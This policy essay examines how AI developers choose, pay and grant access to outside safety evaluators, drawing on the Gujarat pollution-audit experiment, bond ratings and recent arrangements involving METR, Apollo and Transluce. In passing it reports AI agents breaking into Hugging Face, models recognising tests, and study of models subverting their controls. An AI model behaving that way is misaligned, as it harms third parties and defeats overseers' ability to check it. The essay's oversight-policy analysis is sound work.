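An approved auditor still has to earn a living. If the developer it examines also decides whether to hire it again, an honest report can cost the auditor its client. Suppose it has found something serious and can either report it plainly or soften it. In purely financial terms, softening pays when

*d × V > q × L*,

where *d* is the added chance of losing the client after a bad report, *V* the value of future work from that client, *q* the chance of being caught, and *L* what the auditor would then lose.

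A small evaluator might expect £2 million of future work from a developer. If a bad report raises the chance of losing that work from 10 to 40 per cent, *d* is 0.3 and softening the report is worth £600,000. If the evaluator has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, and would then lose its approval at a cost of £5 million, the expected loss is £250,000. Softening the report would be profitable as long as the chance of being caught was below 12 per cent.

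Random assignment lowers *d*, because the developer no longer chooses the next auditor. However, *d* may not fall to zero, since the developer can still complain to the people who run the draw. Re-performance raises *q*. Pooled payment changes neither *d* nor *q* if the developer still chooses which auditor the pool pays, but it stops the developer from withholding the fee or bargaining it down below the cost of the tests. A generous fee raises *L*, because the auditor has more to lose.

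The table compares the small evaluator with a consultancy that also expects £18 million of other business from the same developer. Under the table's assumptions, random assignment cuts *d* to 0.02 for audit work and re-performance raises *q* to 15 per cent.

| Arrangement | Evaluator's gain from softening | Consultancy's gain from softening | Expected loss for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | £600,000 | £6 million | £250,000 |
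| Pool pays, developer chooses | £600,000 | £6 million | £250,000 |
| Random assignment | £40,000 | £5.44 million | £250,000 |
| Re-performance | £600,000 | £6 million | £750,000 |
| All three | £40,000 | £5.44 million | £750,000 |

In every row of the table, the consultancy gains from softening its audit findings. Random assignment stops the developer from choosing who gets its audit contracts, but the developer still chooses who gets its consulting contracts, so random assignment works only if auditors' other ties to developers are also limited.

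Most auditors don't work through a sum like this, and some would report honestly whatever the consequences for them. Others may soften a finding without noticing, because they like the client. The formula also leaves out the temptation to save money by skipping the tests altogether, which turned out to matter a great deal in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required industrial plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the plant's emissions, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

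The regulator certified auditors and could decertify those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, picked 233 at random for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

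1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

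Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

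The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some false reporting remained, as 39 per cent of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings.

Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme. When Duflo and colleagues used the colleges' readings to adjust for real differences between the plants, the gap was about as large but no longer statistically significant, because they had far fewer readings to compare.

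About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and concentrated among the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

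The regulator's enforcement practices probably explain this pattern. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its utilities over 70 per cent of the time, but it did so less than 10 per cent of the time when a plant was less than 50 per cent over the limit. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report, so they had little reason to clean up.

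The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Testing each change separately would have needed many more plants, and some of the changes would probably have failed on their own. Without repeat visits, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and still made up the readings or taken a bribe. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still have won clients. If the fee hadn't covered the cost of measuring, an assigned auditor would still have had a reason to skip the measurements.

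The timing of the bonuses provides some separate evidence for accuracy pay. The pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonuses began. This evidence is weaker than the random comparison because something else could have changed at the same time.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the results might fade over time, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

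Two differences make it risky to expect the same results in AI. The colleges could repeat a reading with the same kind of instrument, but competent evaluators can disagree about how to test a model. Audits in Gujarat were also compulsory, and a plant that didn't submit one could lose its water and electricity. Even so, around 30 per cent of the plants in the study submitted no audit in a given year, and the new rules made no significant difference to that share. A voluntary AI body will find it even harder to get a reluctant developer to take part.

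### Bond ratings and factory audits

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, once charged the investors who used their ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

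While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer roughly $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. This would be expected if fees were influencing the ratings, but not if S&P had simply been too harsh before. Duflo and colleagues cite a later study by Strobl and Xia with a similar result. It compared ratings from an agency paid by issuers with ratings from one paid by investors, and found a wider gap where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

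The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the practice of charging issuers for ratings. It concludes that this practice gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, despite the possible conflict of interest. Its evidence includes the finding that, even among the mortgage-backed securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years.

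This shows that the ratings put the securities in roughly the right order, but not that they were at the right level. If an agency raised every rating by one step, the safer bonds would still have the higher ratings. An AI evaluator with the same bias could rank five models correctly and still pass two that should have failed.

The think tank is right, though, that other payers also have an interest in the result. An investor who already owns a bond loses money if its rating falls. Similarly, a hospital that has built its records system around an AI model might not welcome a bad report on that model, so making customers pay for assessments wouldn't remove the conflict of interest.

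Factory audits give some idea of how much payment alone matters. Clothing, electronics and toy brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers follow rules on issues such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

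Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factories over time, allowing for how many previous audits each factory had had. Auditors reported 6.5 violations on average. They reported 8 per cent fewer when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, and 4 per cent fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. But nobody assigned the payers at random or repeated the audits to find the true number of violations.

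The 8 per cent difference and the 80 per cent fall in false reports in Gujarat measure different things, so they can't be compared directly, but the formula suggests one reason why the first is so much smaller. The brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid probably had much less power to replace its auditor than a plant in Gujarat did. If so, AI bodies should worry more about who chooses the evaluator than about who pays.

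The evidence on long relationships between auditors and clients is mixed. Short and colleagues recommend regular rotation of auditing staff. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better in complex settings, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. A body can follow both suggestions by keeping the same evaluator for several years and replacing part of its team each year, because Short and colleagues measured the effect of individual auditors returning to a factory.

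The audit team's gender mix and training mattered about as much as who paid it. All-female teams reported about 6 per cent more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7 per cent more. Teams reported another 0.14 violations for each extra training course their best-trained member had taken, while postgraduate degrees made no clear difference. A body that works only on auditors' independence would miss some of the easier gains from training.

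### When the developer chooses

In AI, the developer usually chooses and pays its evaluator. Anthropic's agreement with the consultancy Accenture is the largest recent example. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a plan for Faculty, Accenture's AI business, to lead a team that tests Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

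Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although the company says the money should come from pooled or government sources. Neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has more at stake in its relationship with Anthropic than evaluation fees.

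Accenture could damage its reputation and lose clients who have nothing to do with AI if a softened report caused a scandal, so its *L* is large. But a large *L* deters an auditor only if *q* is also big enough, and at present nobody outside the two companies has a regular way to check the work.

Letting the developer choose the auditor requires no new institution and can start at once, and the developer knows which skills the job requires. Before these larger deals began, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) consulted the public about AI accountability. NTIA's *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024) reports that some respondents worried that companies could capture the auditors they hire. The agency favoured more federal support for independent auditing.

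The next stricter option is an approved list of auditors. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a version in which licensed private verifiers would compete for work. Developers would opt in to earn a trusted signal and more legal certainty.

A licence raises *L*, because a verifier can lose it. But Gujarat's auditors also needed a certificate from the regulator, and nearly a third of their readings were still false. Competition makes false reporting worse if developers can tell which verifiers are lenient. For example, if two of ten approved verifiers are lenient and a developer knows which two, it can hire one of them.

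| How the developer gets an auditor | Chance of a lenient one |
|---|---|
| It chooses anyone on the list | 100% |
| The body draws three names and the developer picks one | 53% |
| The body draws three names, the developer strikes one off, and the body draws from the other two | 30% |
| The body draws one name | 20% |

The second figure is 1 − C(8, 3) / C(10, 3), the chance that at least one of three randomly chosen auditors is lenient. Over time, free choice would also give the two lenient auditors all the work, and the other eight would have to relax their standards or stop auditing.

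Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and want urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. Useful terms would require a developer to name its auditor before testing begins and keep it until the assessment ends, unless the body's staff agree there is good reason to replace it. The body should also record every assessment that ends early. Otherwise, a developer could quietly drop an auditor that was about to fail its model and start again with another.

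The terms should also cover what the auditor examines, because even an independent auditor can do little about a risk that the contract excludes. The Center for Democracy and Technology says that a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

### The clearinghouse and the fund

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, oversee them and assign them to assessments, instead of letting developers choose their own. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to finance the system and help new auditors enter the market.

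The clearinghouse would leave the testing to private auditors. The proposal's reasons are that recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and that partisan influence over them has grown. A federal clearinghouse could come under the same influence, so it should assign auditors by a random draw that anyone can check, which gives officials less room to do favours. Officials could still manipulate the rules on who enters the draw, so those rules need as much protection as the draw.

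Because joining and paying the fee are optional, a developer that can't replace its auditor can still leave the clearinghouse. If six developers pay equal fees and one leaves, the clearinghouse loses a sixth of its fee income, and its managers may start to hope that auditors won't upset anyone. The conflict of interest would then have moved from the auditors to the clearinghouse that assigns them. Developers should have to join for several years at a time and pay in advance, so that leaving after a bad report saves them no money until the term ends.

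The other proposal, an AI Assessment Fund, would begin within the industry. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares it with the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen set up the first of these associations to inspect and insure steam boilers.

Leading AI companies would each pay the fund perhaps 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, and compare it to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. It would also:

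- set minimum requirements for assessors, such as experience of attacking models to find weaknesses and good security of their own;
- approve evaluation methods and update them as the technology changes;
- move assessors to a different company after a set period;
- give them a protected way to report interference, and penalise companies that retaliate.

The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founders together and provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. An independent non-profit would run the new fund with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie think this arrangement would also reduce the antitrust risk of competitors pooling their money. The AI Safety Fund is a precedent, since the non-profit Meridian Institute ran it at first.

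A developer that rents its computing power has little capital spending of its own, so under the formula for contributions it could pay far less than a rival of the same size that builds data centres. A fairer formula would charge a percentage of everything a developer spends on computing for its models, whether rented or owned.

The fund may also be too small. Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, four times the largest contribution in the estimate. That money is for building capacity as well as carrying out evaluations, but it suggests that thorough work inside a developer costs much more than Koivula and Tlaie assumed. If the fund can afford only a brief assessment, developers will keep hiring their own evaluators for everything else, and those evaluators will still depend on the developers.

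### Matching skills and protecting secrets

A purely random draw could send a team of biologists to test whether a model can break into computer networks. The body can avoid this by drawing only from evaluators it has approved for that kind of test, but in a specialised field there may be just two or three. If there is only one, the body has to appoint it and should put more effort into repeating that evaluator's tests.

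A developer may also know something about an evaluator that the body doesn't. Letting the developer strike off one name in three would prevent most bad matches. In the earlier example, this raised the chance of a lenient auditor from 20 to 30 per cent, which seems an acceptable trade-off. Staff should record which names each developer strikes off, because an evaluator that every developer rejects is either incompetent or unusually strict, and the body would benefit from knowing which.

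Flat fees give evaluators little reason to do careful work, because they are paid the same for a careless job. Copying Gujarat's accuracy bonus would be difficult. If the body paid evaluators for agreeing with whoever repeats their tests, they would all use the most predictable method, even when it misses something. Paying for each serious problem they report would encourage exaggeration. It would be better to base a bonus on how many deliberately planted faults an evaluator finds, because the body knows in advance what those faults are.

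Developers will also object, with some justification, that assignment forces them to show their secrets to strangers. A company that chooses its own evaluator can pick people it already trusts, while a new draw every year spreads its secrets more widely. If the body picks one of five evaluators at random each year, an average of about 2.4 different evaluators will have examined a developer after three years. A three-year assignment reduces that to one, who has to learn the developer's systems only once.

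The body should check evaluators' security before they enter the draw, and exclude any that a developer's competitor owns. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that assessors could work in secure test environments or use encrypted methods of analysis, which would reduce how much information they take away. A developer could also object to an evaluator on security grounds, but it should have to give evidence, and the body's staff should decide, because otherwise developers could reject any strict evaluator by citing security.

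### Free riders and control of the fund

A voluntary fund gives every developer a reason to let the others pay. Suppose six developers each contribute £10 million a year, and every pound spent on evaluation brings the industry £1.50 worth of public trust, shared equally. Each developer gets £15 million of benefit for its £10 million, so all six are better off with the fund than without it. But if one of them stops paying, it saves £10 million and loses only £2.5 million, its share of the £15 million that its contribution produced.

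The simplest remedy is to assess only contributors' models, which would give developers a reason to contribute if large customers insisted on the fund's assessments. This would leave out developers that don't care about those customers, and their models may be among the most dangerous. The fund should therefore set some money aside to test non-contributors' open-weight models, which it can do without permission. A compulsory levy, like the fee that supports the American audit regulator, would solve the problem more completely, but it would require a law.

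Control of the fund is the harder problem, because pooling makes an evaluator dependent on a single payer. The small evaluator at the start of this section risked £2 million of work from one developer. If it instead expects £6 million from a fund, and a harsh report raises the chance of the fund dropping it by 10 percentage points, softening the report is again worth £600,000, so pooling has not reduced the incentive.

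Developers on the fund's board could, without mentioning a particular report, tighten the eligibility rules in a way that excludes one evaluator, or cut the budget for the kind of test that has embarrassed them. They could also use the board against one another, for instance by steering the strictest evaluators towards a competitor.

The developers that pay should therefore have no vote on which evaluators are eligible, which assessments each one gets or how the fund divides its money. They can advise on costs and report evaluators that behave badly. If the fund wants to remove an evaluator, it should give written reasons and allow an appeal to someone outside the fund.

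The fund also needs a published formula that fixes its income several years ahead. Koivula and Tlaie's plan depends on the Frontier Model Forum for its first money, which is reasonable, since someone has to provide it. The second payment is more worrying because the fund will have published or delivered its first assessments by then, and developers could give more or less depending on how they liked the results. They should commit to both payments before the first evaluator begins work.

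## Securing access and the right to publish

An evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still depend on the developer for access. Transluce takes no payment for its six-week assessment inside OpenAI, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. However, OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details. Even if OpenAI does not want to influence the findings, Transluce's staff know that a bitter dispute over the first report could affect how much access they get for the second.

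A developer can also make a bad finding less likely by shortening the assessment. Suppose an agent takes three days to complete each task and does something dangerous in 1 per cent of tasks, and the evaluator can run 20 copies at once. In six weeks the evaluator can complete 280 runs, which gives it a 94 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour (1 − 0.99²⁸⁰). In one week it can complete 40 runs, and the chance falls to 33 per cent. If the behaviour occurs only in a system outside the agreed scope, the chance is zero. A careful report would state these limits, but many readers will notice only that the evaluator found nothing.

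*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The essay also objects that METR has too few staff and has close social ties to AI companies, which METR discloses.

METR's record is some evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that developers will restrict access for evaluators who criticise them. In May 2026, METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report concluded that the report did not adequately support its main claim, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). The review also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR broader access. But METR had agreed, on other evidence, that the risk was very low, so the episode doesn't show how a developer would react to a report that its model was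 too dangerous to use.

### What an evaluator needs to see

Outside evaluators have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo's example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Tests of a finished model could not have caught that behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in it because it wants to do this kind of embedded work.

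Evaluators also need private documents. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

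The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it gave readers little idea how close the figure was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low. METR also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

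### The evaluators' terms

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators. The forum counts METR, Transluce and SecureBio among the standard's early adopters. Evaluators can use AEF-1 to tell readers what terms they worked under, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which the forum cites as an example of adoption, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It begins with a statement that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. This short disclosure helps readers judge how far to trust the rest of the report. But disclosure can't improve bad terms, and a developer can still insist on them.

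The forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 asks for more. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation organisations. The AI Evaluator Forum lists five conditions for credible work inside a developer:

1. The evaluator is independent and has full editorial control. No developer owns or governs it, has other significant business with it, or pays it according to what it finds.
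2. Each developer brings in several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak directly to the developer's board. Redaction has a time limit and may protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
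4. Developers don't retaliate against unflattering conclusions, for instance with lawsuits, and the evaluator's funding is secure even after it reaches them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the developer's own highly privileged staff, including private conversations with employees. Customers' data is an exception.

The first condition would exclude Accenture, whose partnership with Anthropic became public on the day of the letter, because Accenture is also a major Anthropic customer. The third condition has a large gap, because almost anything about how a company trains a model could count as intellectual property. A developer could therefore remove most of a report and still keep to the grounds listed in the letter.

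### The developers' view

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments*, published a year earlier in August 2025, describes its members' practice and covers the work itself in more detail than the letter. An assessor may repeat a developer's tests, especially those with results close to a danger threshold. This may require a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. An assessor may instead review the design of the tests, for example checking whether a biology quiz measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge. Such a review can't catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test. Thirdly, an assessor may examine the developer's whole argument, from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe. This works best with plenty of time and repeated discussion.

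Both documents call for independent judgement, relevant expertise and clear methods, and neither treats outside assessment as a substitute for other safety work. They differ most on who decides the terms of assessment. The letter's signatories want assessors to have at least the same access as senior staff. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and repeatedly adds that assessment should happen where appropriate. It also notes that repeating a test may be infeasible if doing so would reveal a company's sensitive techniques.

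It makes sense to vary the depth of assessment, because few organisations can do this work and a model far below any danger threshold doesn't need a large team of evaluators on site. But the developer shouldn't choose the depth, because the evaluator may need to check the developer's own view of how dangerous the model is. A mixed-membership body could set the depth in advance for each level of capability, and let an evaluator ask for a deeper assessment when early results are worrying.

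Developers have since moved closer to the evaluators' position. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026. OpenAI wanted assessors to have enough access to challenge its assumptions and examine its safety arguments at several stages, from training to release. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

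### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment, office space and employee-like access. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over their reports. However, it can require certain sensitive findings to be redacted, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety evidence is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so evaluators see it and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

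Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised employee-like access in September. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are more limited. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they don't fulfil the promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work on whether models try to subvert the controls on them. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the evaluators publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

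| Arrangement | Scope | Limits on what the evaluator may publish | Redaction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | No veto | Anthropic may remove non-public information; METR may disclose this and whether it mattered | METR published its October assessment on 5 November |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, covering training, evaluations and internal use | What employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request one |
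| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, a handful of models, selected alignment tests | No results on internal-only models | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI sees the report before release and may request one |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; preliminary agreement to test monitors | Publishes independently | OpenAI may remove confidential information | OpenAI may request one |
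| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Publishes findings as the work proceeds, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI may remove confidential information | OpenAI may request one |

Neither company has a general veto, but two of OpenAI's restrictions come close to a veto on particular subjects. Transluce may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise in such models, the public will not hear from Transluce about the models that matter most. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will at least receive the complete report.

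The other restriction covers what employees tell Apollo. If an engineer says that a team skipped a safety check, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A company needs some protection against an employee who is mistaken, but it would be enough to give the company ten days to correct the statement and then let the evaluator publish both versions.

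OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if any other employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about a manager might well keep quiet under this rule. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that no standards exist for this kind of work. Anthropic also said in September that such standards don't exist.

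Goodfire's agreement, by contrast, is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. Such work can make models safer, but a mixed body shouldn't recognise it as an audit.

OpenAI's terms are better than Anthropic's in some respects. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. Anthropic gives METR much broader access, but METR's first large report after the October announcement shows that little of the resulting evidence may reach the public.

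### A report without most of its evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though with substantial uncertainty. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

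According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes its redaction a greater loss, because other experts might have interpreted it differently.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic on 27 November about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. The company refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

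Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. If a report showed exactly how one company had doubled its rate of progress, others would copy the method, and the report would speed up the progress it was meant to warn about. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so someone without a stake in that lead should decide which passages are too dangerous to publish.

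In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. Cotra's reason is that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so outsiders should be able to judge the evidence for themselves. Publication also lets outsiders see which evaluators are competent, and makes it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one. Other developers can learn details that legal and social obstacles usually stop competitors from sharing privately.

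### Terms for every member

A developer that opens up by itself takes a risk that its competitors avoid. If evaluators can publish bad news about one company's models and not about another's, the more open company will look less safe. Common terms would remove this disadvantage and stop an evaluator that is short of work from accepting worse ones. A mixed body should settle at least the following:

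- *Systems and documents.* Evaluators see what the developer's own risk assessors see, including models in internal use and private versions of safety reports. They publish a list of what the developer refused.
- *Time.* The standard sets a minimum for each kind of test, and days spent waiting for access don't count towards it.
- *Interviews.* Evaluators choose whom to speak to, with no company representative present, and any employee may contact them.
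- *Redaction.* The developer proposes cuts on listed grounds, and a reviewer with no ties to any developer decides. For intellectual property, the developer has to explain how a competitor could use the passage. The report marks every cut.
- *Delay.* The developer gets up to 30 days to check a report, or 90 if it is fixing a weakness that attackers could exploit. After that the evaluator may publish without permission.
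- *Retaliation.* Access lasts for a fixed term of, say, two years. A developer can exclude a person for a security reason, but must accept a replacement from the same evaluator. It may not sue over honest conclusions.

The limit on delay matters because models change quickly. If a developer replaces its main model every three months, a report that arrives 90 days late describes a model that customers are about to stop using. A finding of immediate danger should go to the developer's board and the relevant authorities at once, without waiting for publication.

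Protection also has to cover the developer's employees. In October OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. NPR does not link the dismissal to that work, but it may make colleagues hesitate to help an evaluator. The body could require a developer to explain its reasons to an independent person before dismissing anyone who has recently served as such a contact.

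Developers will find the redaction reviewer hardest to accept, since a mistake could reveal years of research. They could have the right to appeal before publication, with a deadline, and the reviewer could offer to replace a secret figure with a range. In METR's case, a reviewer might have allowed a description of the strongest evidence without the details of Anthropic's methods. This won't always work, because METR said that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret.

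### Protecting secrets from rivals and spies

The more an evaluator sees, the more damage it can do by accident. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had access to the most capable internal models of four competing developers, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem). Earlier this year, a METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, details of which would help anyone planning to break in.

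In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them run publicly available models at METR's expense, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. In May they probed its public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it regards both incidents as near misses and has increased its spending on security.

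One precaution against theft is to keep the material on the developer's premises, where Anthropic and OpenAI both provide evaluators with devices and workspace. But the developer can then log which files the evaluators open and guess what they have found. Only its security staff should be able to read those logs, and they should not share them with the teams being evaluated.

Evaluators could accidentally leak one developer's methods to a competitor, for example by asking whether it has tried a training method they saw work elsewhere. A firewall reduces this risk by preventing people who work on one developer's files from seeing another developer's files or discussing them with colleagues who work on them. It works best with a separate evaluation team for each developer and a waiting period before anyone changes teams.

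Giving each developer a separate evaluation team takes more staff and makes a leak more likely, but each leak exposes only one developer. Suppose five developers each need six evaluators, and each evaluator has a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking secrets or being hacked. One team of six covering all five developers has about a 6 per cent chance of a leak each year, which would expose all of them. Five separate teams need 30 people and have a 26 per cent chance of at least one leak. The expected number of developers exposed is about 0.29 a year in both cases. Separation is therefore worthwhile if losing all five developers' secrets at once is more than five times as bad as losing one developer's, or if the main worry is secrets passing between competitors, and both are probably true for frontier AI.

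Security clearances, for which a government investigates a person's background, suit the few tests that involve classified information. Requiring them for all evaluation work would be a mistake, because they can take months and governments usually restrict them to their own citizens, which would exclude many good evaluators. For other work, the body could run its own checks on evaluators' finances, previous employers and foreign ties.

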